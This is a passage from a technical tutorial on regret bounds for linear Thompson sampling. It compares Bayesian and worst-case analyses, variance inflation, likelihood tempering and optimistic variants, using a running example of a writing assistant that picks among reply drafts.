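The right-hand side grows only logarithmically with T. When *s*ₜ² is at most 2σ², the ratio *s*ₜ²/σ² is at most twice the corresponding term in the sum, so the inequality also bounds the sum of the *s*ₜ². Applying Cauchy–Schwarz again then shows that the sum of the *s*ₜ is at most of order σ√(*d*T), up to logarithmic factors.

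This argument fails for drafts whose uncertainty is much larger than the noise, because the logarithm grows much more slowly than *s*ₜ² when *s*ₜ² is large. The usual version of the lemma rules out such drafts by assuming a fairly narrow prior. Zhu and colleagues track the sum of the posterior standard deviations along the ellipsoid's axes, which is the trace of Σ^{1/2}. They prove that whenever *s*ₜ² exceeds 2σ², the score reduces this sum by at least *s*ₜ/(3*r*). Since the sum cannot be negative, the values of *s*ₜ in all such rounds add up to at most 3*r* times its starting value. In the example, A had *s* = 1 when the assistant first showed it, so the sum had to fall by at least 1/3. It fell from 2 to 1.45.

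### What a wide prior costs

Multiplying the limit on the summed uncertainty by β, which is of order √*d* up to logarithms, gives Zhu and colleagues' result:

$$\mathrm{BayesRegret}(T)=\tilde O\Big(\sigma d\sqrt T+d\,r\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0)}\Big).$$

The tilde notation omits logarithmic factors. The first term depends on the noise and grows with T. The second term, called "burn-in", is the one-time regret from learning about *d* directions from a wide prior.

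An earlier bound by Kalkanli and Özgür (2020) has the order of $d\sqrt{T(\sigma^2+r^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0))}$, so the width of the prior multiplies √T. Take *d* = 10, σ = 0.5, *r* = 1 and T = 10,000, and ignore constants and logarithms:

| Prior | Growing term, new bound | One-time term, new bound | Earlier bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ₀ = I | 500 | 32 | 3,200 |
| Σ₀ = 100 I | 500 | 316 | 31,600 |

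The example with one feature shows how a proof can end up with such a product. With τ = 100, the squared standard deviations add up to about 10,000, nearly all of it from the first round. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to that total bounds the sum of the *s*ₜ by about 10,000, but the actual sum is 199.

The one-time term is the larger of the two until T reaches *r*²Tr(Σ₀)/σ², which is 40 rounds for the narrower prior in the table and 4,000 for the wider one.

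None of these figures predicts the actual regret. With its constants and logarithms included, the new theorem guarantees a regret of at most about 14,500 for the first row of the table. If the actions fill the unit ball, a learner that picked directions at random would have a regret of about 30,800, so the guarantee is informative but loose. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound for action sets that include every direction: with the same numbers, no algorithm can have an average regret below about 350. The figure of 500 is therefore plausible, although the lower bound does not apply to a short list of drafts.

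Zhu and colleagues credit a 2013 paper by Russo and Van Roy with an additive regret bound of order σ*d*√T + *dC* for rewards between 0 and *C*. A Gaussian prior puts no limit on the weights, so no finite *C* bounds the rewards.

The bound also holds, with different constants, for some non-Gaussian priors and noise whose log densities curve downward at least as sharply as a Gaussian's. The lemma is generally harder to prove outside the Gaussian case because the posterior covariance has no closed form, depends on the scores as well as the drafts, and can increase after a score. Hamidi and Bayati (2021) explain these difficulties in *The Elliptical Potential Lemma for General Distributions*, prove a general version of the lemma, and use it to improve the Bayesian regret bound for linear Thompson sampling with changing action sets.

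### Borrowing confidence bounds

Russo and Van Roy had used the match between the draw and the truth in a different way in their earlier work. Let U(*a*) be any number computed from the history for each action *a*. Given the history, the chosen action *a*ₜ and the best action *a*\* have the same distribution, so U(*a*ₜ) and U(*a*\*) have the same average. Writing *f*(*a*) for the expected reward of *a*, the expected regret of the round is therefore

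$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a_t)-f(a_t)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[f(a^*)-U(a^*)\big].$$

If U is an upper confidence bound that rarely fails, the second term is close to zero or negative, and the first is at most about the width of the confidence interval for the chosen action. A UCB algorithm satisfies a similar inequality, but only for the bounds it uses, and if those are too wide, it explores too much. For Thompson sampling, the equation holds for every U, so a proof can use the tightest known bounds without the algorithm having to compute them. Russo and Van Roy used this to obtain a Bayesian regret bound of order *d*√T log T for any compact set of actions.

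### The information ratio

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, take a second route that tracks only the uncertainty about which action is best. They measure it by the entropy

$$H(A^*)=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a),$$

where *p*(*a*) is the probability that action *a* is best. The entropy is zero if the learner is sure of the best action and log K if K actions are equally likely to be best. In the example with four drafts, A, B and D start with probabilities of about 0.45, 0.43 and 0.12, and C is never best, so the entropy is 0.98. After two scores, the probabilities are about 0.86, 0.07 and 0.07, and the entropy is 0.50.

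The information ratio compares what a round costs with what it teaches:

$$\Gamma_t=\frac{(\text{expected regret in round }t)^2}{\text{expected drop in entropy from the score in round }t}.$$

A low ratio means that the learner can have high regret only in rounds where it also learns a lot about the best action. If the ratio never exceeds Γ, Russo and Van Roy prove that

$$\mathrm{BayesRegret}(T)\le\sqrt{\Gamma\,H(A^*)\,T}.$$

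The expected regret of a round is the square root of the product of its information ratio and its information gain. The gains over all rounds add up to at most the initial entropy H(A\*), because entropy cannot be negative. For a fixed total gain, the sum of the square roots is largest when every round has the same gain, so the worst case is a gain of H(A\*)/T in each round. If the ratio is at most Γ, the expected regret in this case is at most √(ΓH(A\*)/T) per round, which adds up to √(ΓH(A\*)T) over T rounds.

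If all rewards lie in an interval of length 1, the ratio is at most K/2 for K actions in general and at most *d*/2 for linear rewards. It would be at most 1/2 if every round revealed what all the actions would have earned.

To prove the linear case, Russo and Van Roy build a K × K matrix. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the change in the expected reward of action *i* when the learner finds out that action *j* is best, multiplied by the square root of *p*(*i*)*p*(*j*). Because Thompson sampling picks each action with the probability that it is best, the diagonal entries add up to the expected regret. Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two means can differ when the distributions are hard to tell apart, implies that the sum of the squared entries is at most half the information gain. With linear rewards, the matrix has rank at most *d*, so the square of the diagonal sum is at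 most *d* times the sum of the squared entries. The squared regret is therefore at most *d*/2 times the information gain.

### Few actions and informative priors

With K actions, the entropy is at most log K, so the linear bound is at most √(*d*T log K / 2). For ten features and 10,000 rounds, this is about 263 with four actions and 644 with 4,000, because the logarithm grows slowly. This is an advantage over bounds of order *d*√T, which do not improve when there are fewer actions. The advantage disappears when the number of actions is exponential in *d*, as when each of *d* features can be switched on or off separately, because log K is then proportional to *d* and the bound is again of order *d*√T.

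An informative prior reduces the bound further. Suppose the designer is correctly 99% sure which of the four actions is best and has no view on the other three. The entropy falls from 1.39 to 0.07, and the bound from 263 to 58. Uncertainty about the weights adds to the entropy only if it affects which action is best, so not knowing whether the brevity weight is 1 or 2 adds nothing if a brief reply is best either way. Zhu and colleagues' bound, by contrast, depends on the prior covariance but not the prior mean, so it stays the same even if the mean makes one draft an obvious favourite.

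Gaussian scores don't fit in an interval of length 1. For such scores, Russo and Van Roy show that the ratio is at most 2*dv*, where *v* is an upper limit on the variance of the next score, including both the noise and the learner's uncertainty about θ. In the example with four drafts, *v* starts at 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the regret bound for 10,000 rounds is about 222. After two scores, *v* is 0.335 + 0.25 = 0.585 and the entropy has also fallen, so the bound for the next 10,000 rounds is about 108. Because *v* includes the prior variance, a wide prior still increases the factor multiplying √T in this bound.

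Entropy is also a poor measure when there are many similar actions. If the assistant replaced draft B with a thousand near-copies before any scores arrived, the entropy could rise from 0.98 to about 3.9, although choosing among the copies hardly matters. With a continuous range of actions, the entropy can be infinite. Dong and Van Roy (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, solve this by counting only the information the learner gains about an approximate answer. Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces*, group the actions so that a wrong choice within a group loses at most ε. Their regret bound uses the entropy of which group contains the best action, and adds εT for the approximation. Finer groups reduce εT but increase the entropy. For linear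 rewards with suitable bounds, the best choice of ε gives a regret bound of order *d*√(T log T), even for infinitely many actions.

*Chained Information-Theoretic bounds and Tight Regret Rate for Linear Bandit Problems* (2024) removes the remaining logarithm for a variant of Thompson sampling that updates its history every two rounds. Its bound of order *d*√T matches the best rate any algorithm can achieve in the worst case. It is not known whether this kind of proof gives the same rate for ordinary Thompson sampling.

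Russo and Van Roy's ratio assumes a fixed set of actions, and therefore a single best action to learn about. When each email has different drafts, the best draft changes too. *Lifting the Information Ratio* (2022) extends the argument to contexts by measuring information about θ instead of about the best action. For a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, it bounds the total uncertainty with the elliptical potential lemma, which the other proof also uses.

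### When the assumptions fail

Average regret can be low even when regret is high for users with unusual weights. Some problems are symmetric enough to rule out large differences between users. In an example from Russo and Van Roy, the true weights have a fixed length and are equally likely to point in any direction, and the actions fill a ball. Thompson sampling then has the same regret for every θ, so the average regret is also the worst case. A list of four drafts has no such symmetry. Hamidi (2021), in *Regret Bounds for Linear Bandit Algs*, reports a proof that the worst-case regret of linear Thompson sampling can grow in proportion to T.

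If the prior is wrong, the posterior is no longer the distribution of the true weights, and the first step of each proof fails. Russo and Van Roy show that the regret is then at most the regret the learner would have if its prior were correct, multiplied by the largest ratio between the true density of the weights and the density the learner assumed. Suppose users' weights have standard deviation 0.5 and the learner assumes 1. The ratio is at most 2 per feature, so the factor is 4 with two features and 1,024 with ten. The bound still grows with T at the same rate, but a bound a thousand times larger is of little practical use. If the learner's prior is too narrow, or has the right width but the wrong mean, the ratio has no upper limit and the result gives no guarantee.

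A wrong noise variance also means that the draw no longer matches the truth in distribution. Suppose the assistant assumes σ² = 0.25, but the real variance is 1. After *n* scores for a single feature, with a vague prior, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.5/√*n*, but the estimate is typically off by about 1/√*n*, which is two posterior standard deviations instead of one. The term that was zero in the first step can now be positive, and the elliptical potential lemma does not bound it, because the lemma bounds only the uncertainty the assistant computes.

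## Regret in the worst case, and how widely to sample

A frequentist guarantee must cover users whom an average-case guarantee does not protect, and it must hold despite some errors in the noise model. To prove one for Thompson sampling, researchers usually modify the algorithm through variance inflation, which keeps the posterior mean but multiplies the covariance by a factor above 1 before the weights are drawn. The learner then explores more than the posterior alone would justify.

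### A guarantee for every user

The theorem of Agrawal and Goyal makes no assumption about how weights vary across users. It assumes that expected scores are linear, that θ and all feature vectors have length at most 1, that no action is worse than the best by more than 1, and that the noise ε is *R*-sub-Gaussian. This last condition means that for every number *u*,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{u\varepsilon}\big]\le e^{u^2R^2/2}.$$

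Gaussian noise with standard deviation *R* satisfies this with equality, so the condition requires tails no heavier than that Gaussian's. Bounded noise satisfies it for some *R*. For a slider from −3 to +3, *R* = 3 is enough whatever the shape of the noise, though a smaller value would do for a user who scores consistently.

The learner computes the matrix B = I + Σφφᵀ and the ridge estimate μ that goes with it, then draws its weights from

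$$N\big(\mu,\;v^2B^{-1}\big),\qquad v=R\sqrt{9d\ln(T/\delta)}.$$

Here δ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret is at most of order

$$d^{3/2}\sqrt T\,\Big(\ln T+\sqrt{\ln T\,\ln(1/\delta)}\Big).$$

If there are only N actions, $d\sqrt{\log N}$ can replace $d^{3/2}$ when it is smaller.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance *R*² and the prior is N(0, *R*²I). The posterior is then N(μ, *R*²B⁻¹), so using the theorem's *v* multiplies the posterior standard deviations by *v*/*R*. For ten features, 1,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, that factor is √(90 × 9.90) ≈ 30, which makes the covariance about 890 times too large. Because *v*² multiplies all of B⁻¹, it also widens the prior. With *R* = 1, each weight starts with a standard deviation of 30, although the theorem assumes that no weight exceeds 1.

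For the writing assistant, which has only two features, the same T and δ give a factor of 13.4. Widening its posterior after two scores by this factor raises the chance of showing draft B instead of A from 11% to 46%. If the estimated gap between the drafts stays at 1.05 points, it takes about two scores for each draft at the matched width, and about 310 for each at the theorem's width, before fewer than one draw in forty favours B.

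### How widening produces the guarantee

The proof shows that a widened draw is optimistic often enough. The uncertainty about action *a*, in units of the noise, is *s*(*a*) = √(φᵀB⁻¹φ). With high probability, the estimated value of every action is within ℓ*s*(*a*) of its true value, where ℓ = *R*√(*d* ln(T³/δ)) + 1. The draw adds a random deviation to this estimate, with standard deviation *v* *s*(*a*). In the example with ten features and *R* = 1, ℓ is 16.4 and *v* is 29.9. Even if the estimate for the best action is as low as the bound permits, the drawn value exceeds the action's true value at least 29% of the time. The general proof uses a cruder lower bound of 1/(4e√π), or about 5%, which does not shrink as *d* grows.

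Agrawal and Goyal then divide the actions into two groups. They call an action saturated if its gap from the best is more than *g* *s*(*a*), where the multiplier *g* allows for errors in both the estimate and the draw. The estimate for a saturated action is already precise enough that its sampled value almost never reaches the true value of the best action. So when the best action's sampled value is at least its true value, the learner almost always picks an unsaturated action, and its regret for that choice is at most *g* times the action's uncertainty.

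That covers about one round in twenty. In the other rounds, the regret is at most *g* times the uncertainty *s* of the chosen action plus 2*g* times that of the least uncertain unsaturated action. Since the learner picks unsaturated actions at least 5% of the time, the uncertainty of the least uncertain one is at most about twenty times the average uncertainty of the learner's choices. The expected regret of a round is therefore at most about 58*g* times the expected *s* of the chosen action. The elliptical potential lemma limits the sum of the chosen actions' uncertainties to order √(*d*T), as in the Bayesian proofs.

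The multiplier *g* is of order *d*, up to logarithms. One factor of √*d* comes from *v*. The other accounts for the largest change a random draw can make to the value of any action when the actions point in every direction. Multiplying *d* by √(*d*T) gives $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$. A UCB rule has only the factor from *v*, so its regret is of order *d*√T, which matches a lower bound that Dani, Hayes and Kakade proved in 2008 for infinite sets of actions.

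The theorem is useful mainly for showing how fast regret can grow. With ten features and *R* = 1, the constants in the proof give a bound larger than T, the most a learner could lose, until T reaches roughly a hundred trillion.

### Where the factor of √d comes from

In any fixed direction, the error in the estimate is typically about one posterior standard deviation. But the error has *d* components, one for each feature, so its total length is about √*d* standard deviations. If the best action points along the error, the learner underestimates its value by about that much, while a random draw changes the value by only about one standard deviation. With a hundred features, the underestimate is about ten standard deviations. Widening the draw by a factor of √*d* makes the change from a random draw comparable to the underestimate.

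With the right prior and noise model, the error points in a random direction given what the learner knows, so alignment is rare unless someone arranges it. An opponent who knows θ and the learner's estimate could arrange it every round by choosing which actions to offer. Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, give the example of a rival firm that has more data on the same customers and might interfere through intermediaries. They also show that the alignment can arise without an opponent.

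### A trap built from small biases

Their first construction fixes every list of actions in advance. The learner assumes that the weights have prior N(0, I) and that the noise variance is 1, and it does not widen its draws. In reality, the weights have variance τ² and the noise has variance σ². The basic block concerns two weights and lasts three rounds:

1. The only action has features (1, 0).
2. The only action has features (0, 1).
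3. Both actions are available, and Thompson sampling picks one.

After two rounds, each estimate is half the corresponding score. In the third round, the chosen weight gets a second score, and its estimate becomes a third of the sum of its two scores. Averaged over users and noise, the sum of the two estimates is then

$$\frac{\tau^2-\sigma^2}{6\sqrt{\pi\,(\tau^2+\sigma^2+2)}},$$

although the true weights sum to zero on average.

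A block without noise shows where the bias comes from. Suppose the weights are 1 and −1. The first two estimates are 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to zero. In the third round, the learner picks the first action 84% of the time, and its estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Otherwise it picks the second action, whose estimate falls from −0.5 to −0.67. The sum is therefore +0.17 more often than −0.17, and averages +0.11. Swapping the two weights gives the same result, so the bias does not cancel across users. The learner shrinks all its estimates towards zero, but it usually uses the third score on the action that looks better, so it corrects this shrinkage more for high weights than for low ones.

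Noise creates a bias in the other direction. The learner also tends to pick a weight whose first score was high by chance, and the second score then lowers that estimate. When τ² = σ², as the learner assumes, the two effects cancel exactly.

Hamidi and Bayati next stack *m* such blocks, each with its own pair of weights, so there are 2*m* features and 3*m* rounds. After those rounds, every round offers two actions. One has all features equal to zero, so it is worth zero. The other, called U for useful, has every feature equal to −1/√*m* if the noise is smaller than the learner assumes.

 

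The true value of U has mean 0 and variance 2 across users when τ² = 1, however many blocks there are, so about 16% of users value it at 1.41 or more. But the biases all point the same way, so their effect on the estimate for U grows like √*m*. Without noise, the estimate is about −0.054√*m* plus 0.58 times the true value, and the draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.91. For a user who values U at 1.41, this gives:

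| Blocks | Features | Estimated value of U | Chance of trying U in a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | +0.28 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | −0.89 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | −4.60 | 1 in 4 million |

Picking the zero action adds φφᵀ = 0 to the precision matrix, so the posterior stays the same. The learner is therefore just as unlikely to try U in the next round, and it loses 1.41 each time it picks the zero action. Hamidi and Bayati prove that regret in this construction grows in proportion to T for a time exponential in the number of features. This happens even when the scores have no noise, so less noisy data than the learner expects can hurt it. They also simulated the noiseless case with up to 262,144 blocks and found the predicted exponential growth in the waiting time.

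The table also shows that the effect is weak at ordinary sizes. With 200 features, there is no trap. With 20,000 features, the estimate for U is five standard deviations below zero, and doubling the width of the draws would raise the chance of trying U to about 1 in 170.

The second construction uses the same three actions in every round and can leave the learner stuck with far fewer features. Suppose there are 300 features, and each true weight has mean 1 while the learner's prior mean is 0. The zero action again has reward 0. The second action has features of −0.1 on the first hundred weights, so its reward is about −10. The third has the same features plus +0.1 on the other two hundred, so its reward is about +10. The learner tries the second action in the first round with probability one quarter. If it does, it gets a score near −10, and its estimates for both the second and third actions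 fall to about −5 because they share those features. From then on, it tries the third action about once in 1,300 rounds and otherwise takes the zero action. With 1,200 features, it would try the third action about once in eight billion rounds.

This kind of error is easier to imagine in practice because a badly centred scale can shift many weights in the same direction. The writing assistant would have a zero action if it could choose to show no draft.

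### Action sets that cannot hide a trap

Thompson sampling needs no widening when the set of actions is the same every round and has a suitably rounded shape. For this case, Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025) prove a frequentist regret bound of order *d*√T log T in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*.

The simplest case is when the actions form a ball of radius 1. The best action for any weights is then the unit vector in their direction, so a draw at a small angle *x* from the true θ gives an action at the same angle. If θ has length 1, the regret is 1 − cos *x*, or about *x*²/2. The action's component perpendicular to θ is about *x*, so its score adds about *x*²/σ² to the precision in that direction, which is roughly proportional to the regret.

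A rough calculation recovers the rate. If the precision in each perpendicular direction is P, then *x*² is about 1/P per direction, up to a constant, and P grows by about 1/(σ²P) per round. P is then of order √*t*/σ after *t* rounds. The regret in a round is about *d*/P, and summing over T rounds gives order σ*d*√T. The calculation does not require the draw to be optimistic. Earlier proofs needed a wider sampling distribution because they left out what a learner gains from a pessimistic draw.

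The general theorem requires the set of actions to contain a small ball around zero, to be smooth (no corners), and to be strongly convex (no flat edges). At a corner, many different draws select the same action, so random weights may not produce varied data. Along a flat edge, a tiny change in the weights can move the choice from one end to the other. Abeille and colleagues express the smoothness and convexity conditions through J(θ), the value of the best action for weights θ. The curvature of J² must lie between two positive constants *m* and M, and the regret bound grows with M/*m*. This ratio can be 1 for a ball or an ellipsoid, and it increases as the shape approaches a cube.

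The condition about zero keeps the learner from getting stuck on the zero action, whose score carries no information about the weights. If the action set contains a ball of radius ρ around zero, then for any sampled weights some action has a predicted reward of at least ρ times the length of the weight vector. The learner picks the action with the highest predicted reward, so that action's feature vector has length at least ρ, and its score always carries information.

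A short list of drafts meets none of these conditions. The four drafts in the example form a triangle, which has flat edges and corners, and zero lies outside it. The list also changes with each email, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed set. Unwidened sampling may still work when the theorem doesn't apply. Abeille and colleagues note that randomised algorithms achieve optimal regret when actions are separate and share no features, although these actions also form corners. Exactly which sets allow the *d*√T rate remains an open question.

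Hamidi and Bayati offer a different condition that permits changing lists. They require the best action to point in varied directions from round to round, so that it rarely lines up with the estimation error. They also require the posterior not to be much wider in one direction than in the others. They measure this by the thinness

$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{d\times\text{largest variance in any direction}}{\text{sum of the variances}}},$$

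which is 1 for a round posterior and at most √*d*. The assistant's posterior after two scores has a thinness of 1.22, against a maximum of 1.41. When both conditions hold, the widening factor need not grow with *d*, apart from logarithms, and the regret is of order *d*√T.

Their modified learner uses a small widening factor when the thinness is low and the full factor otherwise. In a simulation with 50 features and 100 random actions per round, they multiplied the standard deviations by 5 whenever the thinness was at most 2. The thinness soon settled near 1, and the regret was much closer to that of unwidened sampling than of full widening.

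### Tempering the likelihood

Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, read widening as a deliberate discount on the evidence. Their learner raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1 before combining it with the prior. For Gaussian scores, the precision matrix and information vector become

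$$\Lambda_\alpha=\Sigma_0^{-1}+\frac{\alpha}{\sigma^2}\sum_s\phi_s\phi_s^\top,\qquad h_\alpha=\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0+\frac{\alpha}{\sigma^2}\sum_s r_s\phi_s .$$

This is the ordinary update with noise variance σ²/α. With α = 1/*d* and ten features, each score gets a tenth of its usual weight.

For a fixed prior, tempering is only approximately equivalent to variance inflation, although Jaiswal and colleagues state that the two coincide. Multiplying the covariance by *v*² divides the whole precision matrix by *v*², including the prior's contribution. Tempering with α = 1/*v*² divides the scores' contribution by *v*² but leaves the prior's unchanged. The two methods agree exactly if the prior is flat, or if the tempered learner starts from a prior covariance of *v*²Σ₀. Otherwise the tempered mean lies closer to the prior mean, and the tempered distribution is narrower.

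For the writing assistant after two scores, α = 1/2 and a doubled covariance give:

| Sampling distribution | Mean weights | Std. deviation, warmth | Chance of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched posterior | (0.57, −0.49) | 0.58 | 11% |
| Covariance doubled | (0.57, −0.49) | 0.82 | 19% |
| Likelihood tempered, α = 1/2 | (0.45, −0.33) | 0.70 | 22% |

The difference between tempering and Agrawal and Goyal's method shrinks in directions with many scores but persists in directions the learner has never tried. For the designer who gave the warmth weight a prior mean of −1 and a variance of 0.01, once many scores have fixed A's value at 0.4, B can win only if the warmth draw is more than 14 standard deviations above its mean. Tempering does not change that, but Agrawal and Goyal's factor of 13.4 also widens the prior, so B wins about one draw in seven.

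For α = 1/*d*, Jaiswal and colleagues prove that expected regret is at most of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T\log T$, for sub-Gaussian scores and for many other reward distributions. This choice multiplies the standard deviations by about √*d*, or 3.2 for ten features, far less than the earlier theorem's factor of 30. Their bound for a fixed α grows exponentially with *d*. The theorem assumes regularity conditions on the prior and the rewards, including that informative actions exist, so it does not show that tempering avoids the traps above.

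They also give a lower bound of the same order, using a cube of actions in which every feature lies between −1 and 1. The learner only has to get the sign of each weight right. Suppose there are 100 features, the noise variance is 1, and every weight is 10/√T or −10/√T. After T rounds, the matched posterior has a standard deviation of about 1/√T per weight, so its draws almost never have the wrong sign. With α = 1/100, the standard deviation is about 10/√T, and roughly 16% of the sampled signs are still wrong.

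The lower bound therefore measures how much regret tempering adds. It does not show that tempering is necessary, because at α = 1 the bound is exponentially small in *d* and gives almost no information. The derivation also has a gap, since it treats the accumulated noise as Gaussian given the history, although the learner's choices depend on earlier noise. Jaiswal and colleagues state the final version without a formal proof.

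### Adding optimism directly

Two other methods make the learner optimistic without relying on a wide draw alone. Tong Zhang's Feel-Good Thompson sampling changes the posterior so that weights promising high rewards become more likely. It samples from a density proportional to

$$p(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_s(r_s-\theta^\top\phi_s)^2+\lambda\sum_s\min\big\{b,\ \max_a\theta^\top\phi_s(a)\big\}\Big).$$

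The first sum is the usual penalty for prediction errors, weighted by η. The second favors values of θ that predict a high reward for the best action in each past round, up to a cap *b*. Setting λ = 0 and η = 1/(2σ²) gives the ordinary posterior.

Suppose the assistant has seen two emails, each with drafts A and B available, and the weights (0.6, −0.5) and (0.6, 1.0) fit the scores equally well. The best draft is worth 0.6 under the first set and 1.0 under the second. With λ = 1 and a cap above 1, the second set becomes e^{2(1.0 − 0.6)} = e^{0.8} ≈ 2.2 times as likely as the first. In a trap, this bonus keeps growing because every round that offers U raises the probability of weights under which U is good, even if the learner takes the zero action and gets no information.

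According to Jaiswal and colleagues, this method's regret bound matches the *d*√T lower bound. However, the maximum inside the second sum makes the density non-Gaussian. Kitamura and colleagues point out that the method then needs Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces approximate draws through a long random walk. Anand and Liaw compared this variant with standard Thompson sampling.

The absolute-value sampler of Kitamura and colleagues keeps the Gaussian draw but tries both *z* and −*z*, which amounts to maximising

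$$\phi^\top\mu+\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;\beta\,\big|\phi^\top B^{-1/2}z\big|,\qquad z\sim N(0,I).$$

For a fixed action, the average of |φᵀB^{−1/2}*z*| is √(2/π) times *s*(*a*), so the second term averages β*s*(*a*), the same bonus a UCB rule would add. The learner maximises over actions after seeing *z*, so on average its highest value is at least as large as UCB's. The proof can then follow the UCB argument without treating pessimistic rounds separately.

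The regret bound is still of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$. The average above holds for an action chosen before the draw, but the learner picks the action that scores best under the draw, which can make it more optimistic than UCB by a factor of $\sqrt d$. The method also needs a large $\beta$. With ten features, 1,000 rounds, $\delta = 0.05$, and both $R$ and the limit on $\theta$'s length equal to 1, $\beta$ is about 11, and the factor $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ raises it to about 14. Without any widening, taking the absolute value would only double the chance of trying U in the trap with 10,000 blocks, from one in four million to one in two million.

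A variant takes the largest absolute value among several perturbations and rescales it. This variant approaches the UCB rule as the number of perturbations grows, but Kitamura and colleagues have no guarantee on its regret for any finite number.

### Choosing a width

The table gives each width as a multiple of the matched standard deviation, for ten features, 1,000 rounds, δ = 0.05 and *R* = 1. The regret bounds omit logarithmic factors.

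| Method and source | Regret | Main assumptions | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwidened, Zhu and colleagues | *d*√T on average over users, plus a one-time term | Correct prior and noise model | 1 |
| Unwidened, Hamidi and Bayati | Proportional to T for a time exponential in *d* | Wrong prior or noise variance, and a zero action | 1 |
| Unwidened, Abeille and colleagues | *d*√T | Fixed, smooth, strongly convex set around zero | 1 |
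| Widened, Agrawal and Goyal | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | Any θ of length up to 1, sub-Gaussian noise, changing lists | 30 |
| Tempered, Jaiswal and colleagues | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | Regularity conditions, informative actions | About 3 |
| Absolute value, Kitamura and colleagues | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | Fixed set, sub-Gaussian noise | 14 |
| Feel-Good | *d*√T | Accurate draws from a non-Gaussian density | Bonus in the posterior |
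| UCB | *d*√T | Sub-Gaussian noise, exact maximisation | Bonus of 11 |

For a changing list of drafts and an arbitrary user, none of these results guarantees low regret for unwidened Thompson sampling. Narrower draws nevertheless did better in experiments. Chapelle and Li got their best advertising results from draws narrower than the posterior. Unwidened sampling also beat the widened version in the route-finding simulations of Kitamura and colleagues, although its regret seemed to grow at close to $d^{1.5}$. On the ball, its growth was consistent with the linear rate that Abeille and colleagues proved. But these experiments report averages over ordinary problems, and a rare case of high regret would barely affect those averages.

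A reasonable default for the writing assistant is therefore the matched width, with a prior that is not too narrow and a noise variance that errs on the high side. This is a judgement based on simulations, and no theorem covers it. If the assistant can choose to show nothing, the designer should make it show a draft in a small fixed share of the rounds where it would otherwise show nothing, and should watch for long runs of the same uninformative choice. Forcing an occasional draft does little harm and removes the mechanism that both of Hamidi and Bayati's constructions depend on.

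Moderate widening is a precaution with little downside if the designer doubts the model. Even in the trap with 10,000 blocks, doubling the width made the learner try U about once in 170 rounds. Doubling also means the learner needs about four times as many scores to rule out a poor draft, since the number needed grows with the square of the width.

For a short list of options, a UCB rule is usually the better choice if other people can manipulate the list or the designer needs a guarantee for every user, because its worst-case bound is smaller by a factor of up to √*d*. Full widening makes more sense when there are too many options for UCB to maximise over.

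## Feedback that is not Gaussian, and posteriors that must be approximated

Many interfaces use a thumbs up or down, a rating from one to five, or a choice between two drafts instead of a slider, and even a slider cuts off opinions beyond its ends. A designer can still code such feedback as numbers and run the Gaussian update on them, which usually works well in the middle of the scale and less well towards the ends.

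### Scores cut off by the slider

Clipping hardly affects the running example. Expected scores lie between −1 and +1, and with half a point of noise the observed scores almost never reach −3 or +3, so the Gaussian update needs no correction.

If a user's opinions of two drafts average 3.0 and 3.5 before the slider cuts them off at 3, the recorded scores average 2.80 and 2.96, and the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.16. If the assistant predicts 3.5 for a draft and receives a 3, the Gaussian update lowers its estimate, although 3 is the highest score the user could give. An assistant that also learns σ² will underestimate it, because about two thirds of these scores are recorded as exactly 3, which hides the variation in the user's opinions.

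The assistant can correct for this by treating the top score, 3, as "3 or more". The likelihood of a top score is then F((θᵀφ − 3)/σ), where F is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so a top score can only raise the estimate. Scores inside the range keep their Gaussian likelihood. The posterior is no longer exactly Gaussian, so the assistant needs an approximation like the one for thumbs.

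### Thumbs up or down

The usual model for a binary label is logistic. The probability of a thumbs-up is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta^\top\phi}},$$

so θᵀφ is now the log odds of approval. A value of 0 means 50% approval, 1 means 73% and 3 means 95%. The reward is still linear on this scale, and Thompson sampling still shows the draft with the largest θᵀφ.

A Gaussian prior combined with this likelihood does not give a Gaussian posterior. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. As Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* sets out, the program first finds the most probable weights θ̂ by gradient ascent, then takes the curvature of the log posterior at θ̂ as the precision matrix. With a general prior covariance, this is

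$$G=\Sigma_0^{-1}+\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,\phi_s\phi_s^\top,$$

where *p*ₛ is the probability of approval that θ̂ predicts for item *s*. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) takes the place of 1/σ² in the Gaussian update. It is 0.25 for a draft with even odds and 0.0475 for one with 95% approval, because a thumbs-up that the assistant already expected says little about the weights. To choose a draft, the assistant draws weights from N(θ̂, G⁻¹).

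Suppose the prior is N(0, I) and draft A, with features (1, 0), gets a thumbs-up. The log posterior for the brevity weight θ is −θ²/2 + log *p* plus a constant. It peaks where θ = 1 − *p*, which gives θ̂ = 0.401 and *p* = 0.599. The approximation's precision is 1 + 0.599 × 0.401 = 1.240, so its variance is 0.806. The exact posterior has mean 0.413 and variance 0.829, so the approximation is close even with a single label.

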